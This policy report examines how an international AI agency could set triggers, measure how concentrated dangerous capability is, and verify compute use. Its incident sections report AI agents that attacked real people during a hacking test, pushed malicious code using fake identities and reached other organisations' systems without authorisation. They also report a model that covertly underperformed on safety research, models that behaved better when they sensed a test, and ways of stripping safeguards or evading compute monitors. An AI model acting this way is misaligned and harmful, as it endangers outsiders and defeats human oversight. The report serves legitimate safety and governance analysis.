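Other proposals attach a response to each level of danger. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would leave low-risk AI without international regulation and require licences for higher-risk systems. Developers could build very high-risk systems only in a joint international laboratory, and could not build extremely dangerous ones until sufficient safety measures existed. These rules make the consequences of each level clear, but someone still has to decide which level a system belongs to.

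### Five tests of a good trigger

Governments could judge any proposed trigger condition by five tests:

1. **Observable.** Outsiders can tell whether the condition has occurred.
2. **Agreed beforehand.** Governments settle the wording before they know which country or company it will affect.
3. **Early enough.** There is still time to act, bearing in mind that the IAEA needed eight or nine years to reach its first inspection.
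4. **Hard to manipulate.** Neither a company that wants to avoid the step nor a campaigner who wants it can easily produce the result they prefer.
5. **Tied to a named response.** Everyone knows what happens next.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, shows why it matters to agree on conditions in advance. It imagines commitments that someone might have written in 2020, such as pausing AI development if a model appeared deceptive. It argues that models have since met or nearly met all these conditions, and that companies should therefore pause. The essay has a fair complaint that people get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them. But no company made those commitments, and anyone who chooses a trigger afterwards can choose one that events have already met.

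The table applies the five tests to the kinds of evidence that governments are most likely to use.

| Evidence | Observable? | Agreed beforehand? | Early enough? | Hard to manipulate? | Named response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability results | Yes, if testers have full access | Yes, since a test and a pass mark can be fixed | Often, if testing comes before release | No. A developer can test half-heartedly, and a model may recognise a test | Only in companies' own policies and some laws |
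| Incidents | Only if someone notices and reports them | Yes, by type of incident | Sometimes, when the incident is a near miss | Partly. A company can avoid looking | Reporting duties in the EU and California |
| Expert judgement | The verdict is, but the reasoning may not be | The panel and voting rule can be, but not the verdict | Yes, potentially the earliest | Partly. Governments can influence appointments | None at the UN, whose panel may not prescribe |
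| Harm already done | Usually, though the cause may be in dispute | Yes, as deaths or financial losses | No | Mostly | None agreed for AI |

No single kind of evidence passes every test, so a workable trigger would probably combine several kinds. A capability result could start a temporary measure, such as extra reporting, which an independent panel could then confirm or cancel within a fixed period. A regulator could also use compute thresholds, which it can apply before a model exists, though they measure the resources used to build a model rather than what it can do.

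### Hacking ability

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models' hacking ability on simulated company networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on one of them, which simulated a small and weakly defended company. AISI then built harder networks with advice from the government's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

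OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy without human help in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The fastest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

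The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) therefore concludes that AISI did not show that users of the public version could break into a real company. That is correct, but safeguards protect only against people who use the model through OpenAI. They would do much less if someone stole the model or a less scrupulous developer built a similar one.

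AISI reads the result as evidence of a rapid advance since April and says it supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", the top level on the company's own cyber risk scale. The National Cyber Security Centre says organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

Whether the models crossed a red line depends on its wording. The IDAIS statement bans the ability to carry out damaging attacks autonomously, and the test is strong evidence of that ability, though nobody lost any money. One of the Global Call's examples covers only the "uncontrolled release" of agents that can attack hardened critical infrastructure. Zero Energy imitates a corporate network, and the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has safeguards, so the models did not clearly cross that line. They also met none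 of the UN thresholds, because they were doing what the testers had asked.

The Global Call quotes OpenAI's policy on models above the critical level of hacking ability, which is to "halt further development" until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI can therefore resume work once it is satisfied with its own safeguards. An international trigger would need someone else to decide whether the safeguards are adequate.

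*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected its test to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the network, while the newer models solved it every time. A trigger based on a full break-in would have given no warning between those two results. Governments would do better to use a trigger based on partial progress, such as a model reaching the halfway point of an attack, which is the same idea as Karnofsky's buffer.

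### Agents that acted on real systems

Cyber range results measure what a model can do when it attacks on request. In July 2026, AISI found models attacking people they had not been asked to attack.

It was running a hacking exercise in which an agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. They stopped the exercise and reviewed all 122 runs, which involved seven models. In 10 of them, agents had acted on the live internet against real people and organisations, as AISI's *Incident Report* describes.

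| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because people were alert.

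AISI was partly responsible. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' safeguards and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Errors in some instructions also led agents to believe the task had no permitted solution. But this does not fully explain what happened, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

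Another possible excuse is that Mythos 5 believed the people were part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by recreating the situation with simulated targets. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

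Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* treats the episode as one of a series of incidents that point to a problem of control. In its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI says this was the first time it had seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting, but that a few events under unusual conditions cannot show how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

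By the UN thresholds, the July test is evidence that the operators did not fully control the system, but not that they were unable to contain it. No agent broke out of the isolated environment or attacked AISI's own systems, and staff shut everything down within about an hour of discovering the problem. However, the behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before the discovery, and AISI was not monitoring the exercise itself, so the problem was left for general security monitoring to catch. Tracing the agents was easy only because AISI owned the machines they ran on. If someone had run the same agent from rented computers and kept no records, outsiders might have struggled to tell who was behind the fake identities.

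When AISI tested newer Claude models in the same scenario, they attacked less often, and their outputs more often mentioned being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks. If models behave well because they detect a test, a trigger based on test results could stop being met even though the danger had not changed.

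#### The companies' own disclosures

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed related incidents that summer. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that OpenAI made a security disclosure on 21 July, after its agents had breached Hugging Face's systems, and that AISI later compared the disclosure with its own case. Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July and later added a fourth. In all four, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems.

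Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a configuration error had connected the Anthropic models to the open internet, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access. Because the models did not have to break out of anything, these cases are weaker evidence of loss of control than the July test, but better evidence that a careful company can fail to notice an attack by its own AI. The fourth incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August, after its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

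The UN's scientific panel went furthest in its interpretation, suggesting that the OpenAI incident might make AI safety a matter of collective security. The incidents at least show that one organisation's AI test can harm others that had no say in it, possibly in another country. They are a good argument for compulsory incident reporting. The argument for inspectors is less direct, because inspectors would have had to find what Anthropic overlooked for seven months despite having full access to its own records.

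### A model that did worse work without saying so

In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published on 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported that staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles while helping with safety research. To measure this, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the stated purpose was to make AI more capable, and about 10% when it was to make AI safer. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

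The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Many of the tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI says that an open refusal would arguably have been right. But the model appeared to be trying when it was not. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed this, and the company did not find the exact cause, though it saw the gap grow during one stage of training.

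The IDAIS red line on deception concerns systems that can consistently mislead people about whether they could cross the other lines. GPT-6 Astra did not clearly do this, because it held back on research tasks rather than hiding a dangerous ability in a test. A model that underperformed in the same way on a test of weapons knowledge would come much closer to crossing the line, and its developer might then report a reassuringly low score in good faith. OpenAI's result therefore matters most as a warning about capability tests. A treaty that relied on such tests would need an independent way to check that a model was really trying.

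The behaviour took place inside one company and caused no known harm to anyone outside it, so it does not by itself justify an international power. But it makes the first UN threshold harder to dismiss, because developers already use models to help make later models safe.

### Weapons advice for novices

Karnofsky describes an ideal test in which amateurs would try to make a real biological weapon with and without an AI adviser. Nobody could run it safely, so he suggests using harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty instead.

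Hong and colleagues (2026) ran roughly this kind of experiment in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

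On this evidence, the models of mid-2025 were not close to Karnofsky's tripwire. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a modest benefit from AI. It also did not test how much the models could help people who already had some training.

In September 2026 Anthropic treated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached its lower threshold for biological and chemical risk, which concerns help with known weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns new weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

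These findings do not contradict the trial, because they concern later models and a company's precautionary rules. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, developers had released stronger models than the ones in the trial. Short of an attack, a laboratory trial is probably the most convincing evidence governments could have of this danger, but a trigger that required such a trial would always rest on evidence about an earlier generation of AI.

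## Concentration as a condition: how few actors hold the danger

A danger can be severe without being concentrated. If any chemistry student could learn to make nerve gas from free software, the danger would be extreme, but inspectors would have no short list of places to visit. The UN's advisers made concentration a condition for a stronger institution but did not define the term, which could refer to capability, power or harm.

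### Capability, power and harm

Capability is concentrated when only a few developers can build the dangerous systems. This definition of concentration fits best with an agency that has inspectors, because those are the developers it would inspect.

Power is concentrated when a few companies or governments make decisions that everyone else has to live with. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI raised this concern several times. It wrote that AI development "concentrates power and wealth on a global scale", and that leaving governance to a few developers and their host countries would be deeply unfair to people who had no say. But it mostly proposed economic remedies, such as a fund to help poorer countries use AI and shared training data for local start-ups. Inspectors would do little about this, because a company could pass every safety test and still dominate its market. Smaller rivals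 might also struggle to afford the tests.

Harm is concentrated when it falls on particular places, groups or systems. The Advisory Body wanted to avoid placing AI's risks on the most vulnerable people or on future generations. A specialised regulator is often the best answer to concentrated harm. If AI mainly endangered banks, the Financial Stability Board could take the lead. But harm that starts in one system can spread far beyond it. Claude Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code to only one software project in July 2026, but thousands of programs can depend on a single public project.

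Governments could therefore agree that AI's risks are concentrated and still want different institutions. The case for an inspectorate depends mostly on capability.

### Why the number of developers matters

When there are few AI developers, an agency is more necessary, because a handful of companies in one or two countries choose how much risk everyone else bears. It is also more practical, because inspectors would have few companies and sites to check.

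If the capability spreads, these two arguments no longer support the same conclusion. Suppose each developer has an independent 1% chance each year of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is then about 5% with five developers (1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup>) and about 63% with 100 (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). Precautions would matter much more with 100 developers, but the agency would have 20 times as many to find and inspect. A government that took the UN advisers' wording literally would be less inclined to create an agency when there were 100 developers, even though a disaster would be more likely.

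The calculation overstates the danger if the extra 95 developers have only older, weaker models. But the Advisory Body expected AI to spread, and wrote that this would weaken "the illusion" that any state or group of states could control it.

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an AI version of the IAEA is unlikely because a complete ban would be practically impossible to verify. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he says that the technology spreads quickly, has a great many users and fits into many other systems. His objection is strong against supervising everyone who uses AI, but weaker against an agency that monitors only the largest training runs, which few organisations can afford.

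### Who has the compute

Compute is the easiest part of this concentration to measure. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates who owns and uses the world's AI chips, and Gomes cites its country-level figures.

| Measure | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own | 71%, up from 63% in early 2024 | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| AI compute that OpenAI uses | 10% to 15% | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
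| AI compute that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta use together | Probably under half | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| American share of the performance of AI chip clusters | About three-quarters | 2025 | Gomes |
| Chinese share of the same | About 15% | 2025 | Gomes |

Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent most of it from a few cloud companies. An agency could therefore learn a good deal about the leading developers from those companies. But the leading developers were probably using less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and another organisation could rent some of the rest to train a model.

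Everyone else's compute can also grow while the largest owners' share rises. The share outside the five companies fell from 37% to 29% between early 2024 and the end of 2025, but the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the world's total stock grew at the same rate, the other owners had almost four times as much compute at the end of that period as at the start.

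#### Horinger and Colossus 2

The gap between the United States and China is visible at individual sites. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, compared Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They used satellite images of Horinger's cooling equipment to estimate how much power its computers could use, and Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They put Horinger's working capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000.

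Huawei's Horinger site has roughly 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Among the Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye examined, only two others are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, which would still leave it far behind. China has plenty of electricity, but US export controls have held back its chip industry. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's total output of computing power at about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

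Even so, 7% of the largest site is a lot of compute. If each H100-equivalent sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, Horinger could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 36 days. A country can be far behind the leader and still carry out training runs that an international agreement would be meant to cover. China's smaller share is therefore a poor reason to leave it out of the agreement.

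### How quickly capability spreads

A capability stops being concentrated once someone publishes the weights of a model that has it. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model at hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The gap may be widening for Chinese developers, which release many of the leading open-weight models. Ahmed (2026) suggests in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that these developers could fall as much as nine months behind.

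If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind the leading models, anyone could download a model able to break into Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's hardest test network, by about July 2027. An AI agency built at the IAEA's pace would not begin inspections until about 2035. The 2027 date is a rough projection, because Epoch AI measured the lag on its own index, not on the institute's network.

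Safeguards offer little protection once a model has been downloaded. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers undermined a model's safeguards by training it on as few as ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's own customisation service on one of its closed models, so closed models share this weakness. But OpenAI can change or withdraw that service, whereas no developer can withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Retraining on ten examples also uses too little compute to reach any plausible threshold.

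Chips spread too, sometimes illegally. Gomes describes a network, broken up by the US Justice Department, that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $31,000 each, that would be roughly 5,000 chips.

The spread has limits. Copying a model costs almost nothing, but running thousands of copies at once takes a great many chips, so a small criminal group could not match the scale of a large company or state. There is also little sign yet of widespread harm. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This is only mildly reassuring, because a poll of the public would probably miss a rare but disastrous attack, such as one on a power grid.

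New capabilities still tend to appear first in a few closed models. For hacking, other models take about half a year to catch up, and during that time governments know roughly who has the latest abilities. An agency could use that time to warn power companies and get software flaws fixed, but it could not expect to keep the abilities scarce for long.

### How efficiency erodes compute thresholds

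Other developers can also catch up by training their own models, and better algorithms keep reducing the computation this takes. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train now could be matched with about 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> in two years. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used a slower rate, about threefold a year, in their work on a draft AI treaty.

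The table shows both rates and the number of H100 chips needed to finish the training in 100 days if each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second.

| Years from now | Operations, at sixfold a year | Chips | Operations, at threefold a year | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 29,000 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 29,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4,800 | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 9,600 |
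| 2 | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 800 | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3,200 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 130 | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1,100 |

At the faster rate, the smuggled chips would be enough after one year. After two years, the cost of the chips would fall from about $900 million to about $25 million, and the training run would be well below both a 10<sup>26</sup> threshold and the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> threshold.

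Small developers may not gain this much. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In an invented example, a technique makes a run of 10<sup>20</sup> operations only 1.1 times as efficient, but a run of 10<sup>25</sup> four times as efficient. Companies also keep some of their best methods secret, so outsiders may have to wait for them.

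More efficient training has already undermined the 10<sup>26</sup>-operation threshold. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that some of these models set performance records, and that Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. A rule that applied only to models above 10<sup>26</sup> would have missed most of a leading developer's models that year.

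backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. A reply points out that Kaplan was describing most of the models, so the most powerful ones, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Both points are fair. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> may still catch the very largest models, but it no longer covers everything near the frontier.

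### Whether thresholds can keep up

Governments can lower a threshold. Anthropic has proposed since June 2026 that rules for large developers should start at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the change to affect his company more than most other developers because he believes it trains its models more efficiently. But if algorithms improve sixfold a year, cutting the threshold to a tenth offsets only about 15 months of progress. Governments would have to keep lowering it, preferably through a quick procedure like the one for adjusting the ozone treaty.

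Each cut would also bring in more developers. If the threshold fell as fast as efficiency improved, it would keep covering models of a given ability, but within two years inspectors would have to find clusters of 800 chips, about 1% of Horinger's capacity. If it rose with the largest training runs instead, the list of sites would stay short, but anyone could build the previous year's most dangerous models without declaring them. A sensible compromise would be to inspect the few largest sites and require only simple declarations from the rest. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would ban research into more efficient training to avoid the problem, but governments would find that much harder to accept.

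Defenders of compute thresholds can also reply that the most advanced models still need the most compute. More efficient algorithms also help the leading developers, which have the most chips to run them on. Epoch AI reports that the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and estimates Anthropic's computing bill for July to September 2026 at almost $10 billion. Companies would be unlikely to spend this much if a small cluster were enough to stay ahead.

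This is a good argument for watching the largest developers, but a weaker one for counting operations in single training runs. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year even though most of its models used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so much of the money probably goes to experiments and serving customers. A threshold based on all the compute a developer controls would cover more of this activity.

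Another option is to measure the models themselves. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would cross each limit only after getting better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this measure omits reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit on loss alone could also encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which carries its own safety risks.

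Anthropic would instead assess what finished models can do, whether they can escape monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal processes. These assessments measure the danger more directly than a count of operations does, but evaluators can apply them only to developers they know about. An agency would still need to track compute to find the others.

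## Verifiability as a condition: whether a breach could be detected

A government that limits its own AI companies risks handing an advantage to foreign rivals, so it will want to see that those rivals face the same limits. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that an agreement will probably change little if nobody can detect cheating, and that better detection methods make new agreements possible. It cites the 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, which became realistic partly because experts had found new ways to verify missiles.

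By the same reasoning, an agency's inspections are worth their cost and intrusion only where they have a reasonable chance of finding a breach. Where they do not, honest states would fall behind dishonest ones, and clean reports could create false confidence, as they did in Iraq before 1991. Detection has to come early enough for others to respond, though it does not have to be certain. A site like Huawei's at Horinger could finish a banned training run in about five weeks, so an inspector who visited every three months might arrive too late.

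Some rules are worth keeping even if rivals cheat. A company that protects its models from theft, for example, also protects its own investment. Verification matters most for rules that slow a country's AI development.

### What inspectors could check

A working paper from the research organisation RAND, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that companies used their declared compute as they said, and that nobody is using large amounts of compute in secret. The second task is harder because it means proving a negative.

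*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware methods on a four-point scale from deployable now to speculative. The table simplifies those ratings and adds the methods that rely on people, which Baker and colleagues assess.

| Method | What it shows | What it misses | Intrusiveness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records of chip production and sales | How many advanced chips exist and who bought them | Smuggled chips, and what owners do with the rest | Low | Trade data ready, chip register in development |
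| Chip location checks | Roughly where a chip is | What it is computing | Low to moderate | In development |
| Satellite images and power use | Large data centres and their approximate capacity | Small sites, and the purpose of the computing | Low | Ready |
| Cloud companies' records | Who rented which chips, and for how long | Data centres that developers own | Moderate | Ready |
| Replaying parts of a declared training run | Whether the run happened as described | Undeclared runs | High, unless encryption protects the data | In development |
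| Sensors and network taps | Whether known chips are doing the declared work | Chips at hidden sites | Moderate to high | In development |
| Activity logs built into chips | How many operations a chip performed | Older chips without the feature | High | In development |
| On-site inspection | Chips, wiring, seals and records | Activity between visits | High | Ready |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden sites and false records | Whatever insiders do not know or will not tell | High | Ready, but of uncertain effect |
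| National intelligence | Potentially any of these things | Evidence that a government cannot share | High, and without consent | Ready |
| Joint approval, with hardware that blocks a run until several governments sign | That those governments agreed to the run | Runs on other hardware | Very high | Speculative |

#### Finding the chips

Chips are easiest to track at the factory. A United Nations brief on verification (2025) estimates that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. A register could give each chip an identity and follow it until its owner scrapped it, much as the IAEA accounts for nuclear material. The register would be least reliable for chips sold before it began. Harack and colleagues also warn that the best consumer graphics processors are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so governments would have to either register these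 processors too or limit what they can do.

Location checks would show whether a registered chip had moved. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. Light travels about 600 kilometres in two milliseconds, so a chip that answers within that time must be less than 300 kilometres from the server, since the signal has to travel there and back. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years.

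Nvidia plans to require location checks from specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia's tracking tool covers 100,000 chips but that the company has given no start date. The article also cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. Checks with that accuracy could reveal that a chip was in the wrong country, but often not which building it was in.

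Satellites and electricity records help find large sites. A hundred thousand H100 chips, rated at 700 watts each, need 70 megawatts before cooling, and infrared cameras can detect the heat. But 800 chips, which might be enough to match today's largest models in two years, need only about 0.6 megawatts, as much as many ordinary commercial buildings use. Power use alone also doesn't show whether a site is training AI or doing other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

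#### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors could check a declared training run by replaying parts of it. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals, along with a record of the data it used. Inspectors would pick some intervals at random, repeat the calculations and see whether they got the same result. If the developer had falsified 100 of a run's 1,000 intervals, replaying 20 would catch at least one false interval about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>) and take 2% of the original computing. Ansari says that researchers have not yet shown such methods to be secure against a determined cheat. Inspectors would also need to check that all the declared work added up to the site's capacity, since a replay cannot reveal a second, undeclared run.

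Sensors outside the chip could help with that. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current flowing into a GPU, the type of chip most often used for AI. He fitted a statistical model to the current during permitted work (idling and running finished AI models). The statistical model flagged at least 99.9% of the short periods in which the chip was training, including when Kimpson tried five ways of disguising it. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a typical delay of three seconds.

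Kimpson's monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would set off more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so an agency would have to look for patterns across many chips. The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work at the start. If the operator corrupts it, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of a problem, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording.

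Logs inside the chip would be more precise. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for the operations it performs, but they are designed for finding faults, and a chip's owner could interfere with them. Ansari argues that governance hardware need not be tamper-proof, as long as it makes cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and leaves traces when a state cheats, as the IAEA's seals do. A government laboratory could alter a few chips by hand, but not thousands. Ansari considers a hidden flaw inserted at the factory a more serious threat, because it would affect every chip in a production run.

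#### Relying on people

On-site inspection is the only one of Ansari's six verification methods that is ready now. Inspectors can count chips, examine cables, install seals and question staff. But they learn very little about what a server is computing by standing next to it, so their visits would be far more useful once the sensors and replay methods worked.

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. A large secret project involves many people, any of whom might report it, but Baker and colleagues say how well this works depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. An engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret military project could face prison. National intelligence agencies can look for the same evidence without permission. But governments may not believe one another's intelligence, and the agency that collected it may refuse to reveal how it did so.

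Baker and colleagues recommend using several methods that fail in different ways. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of catching a breach, at least one would catch it 87.5% of the time. The benefit would be smaller if one deception could defeat all three, such as falsifying a list of chips that they all relied on.

### How long preparation would take

Harack and colleagues made four pessimistic assumptions:

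- Developers will be able to train large models across scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of compute can do.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to cover even the most sensitive of that work.

They reasoned that a system designed for these conditions should also work in easier ones. Their main finding is that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology, though some would need large investments first.

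| Example of an agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pooling resources for a joint goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
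| Regulating computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

An agency that oversaw frontier AI would mainly regulate computing in data centres. To oversee that computing, Harack and colleagues prefer devices outside the AI chip, such as monitors on network cables. They think engineers could design, build and install these devices in perhaps as little as several months of focused work. New functions inside AI chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's compute.

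Ansari's timetable is longer. He cites an estimate that new chip features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of those chips to come into use. If work had started in 2026, the features would be in wide use between about 2032 and 2034. Governments can require such features only while a few companies in a few countries make the chips, and Ansari thinks this leverage could weaken by 2032 in a pessimistic case or 2036 in an optimistic one. The ratings and scenarios are one researcher's judgement of published work, so secret projects may be further ahead.

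The two timetables conflict less than they seem to, because the shorter one is for devices that engineers could add to existing data centres. That timetable is still optimistic, and Harack and colleagues themselves say that the difficulty, cost and duration of installing network monitors on a large scale are unknown.

Seventeen months after their report, the technical tools were still not ready to deploy, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert. The forecast depended on a serious effort by governments, so this does not refute it. In July 2026 senior figures from the leading AI developers asked the US government to support such an effort. In their letter, quoted by Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of progress across the frontier.

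*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, an article by developers of the tools it covers, describes two early engineering projects. Amodo, a hardware firm, is building a pilot system that intercepts network traffic from a rack of Nvidia chips and repeats some of their calculations. Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. Independent attacks are stronger evidence than a developer's own demonstration, but a few racks are far smaller than a site with 100,000 chips.

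Other parts of building an agency may take longer than the technology. At the IAEA's pace, inspections would start in about 2035, and by then even Ansari's slower methods might be ready. The engineering would delay inspectors only if governments moved much faster than they did on nuclear energy, or if they postponed the research until after signing a treaty.

### Uranium and software

The strongest objection to an IAEA for AI is that no instrument can measure what a model can do. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, which help determine whether it could fuel a bomb. But one AI model might do nothing more than harmless translation while another of the same size can hack at an expert level, and nobody could tell them apart by examining the computers they run on.

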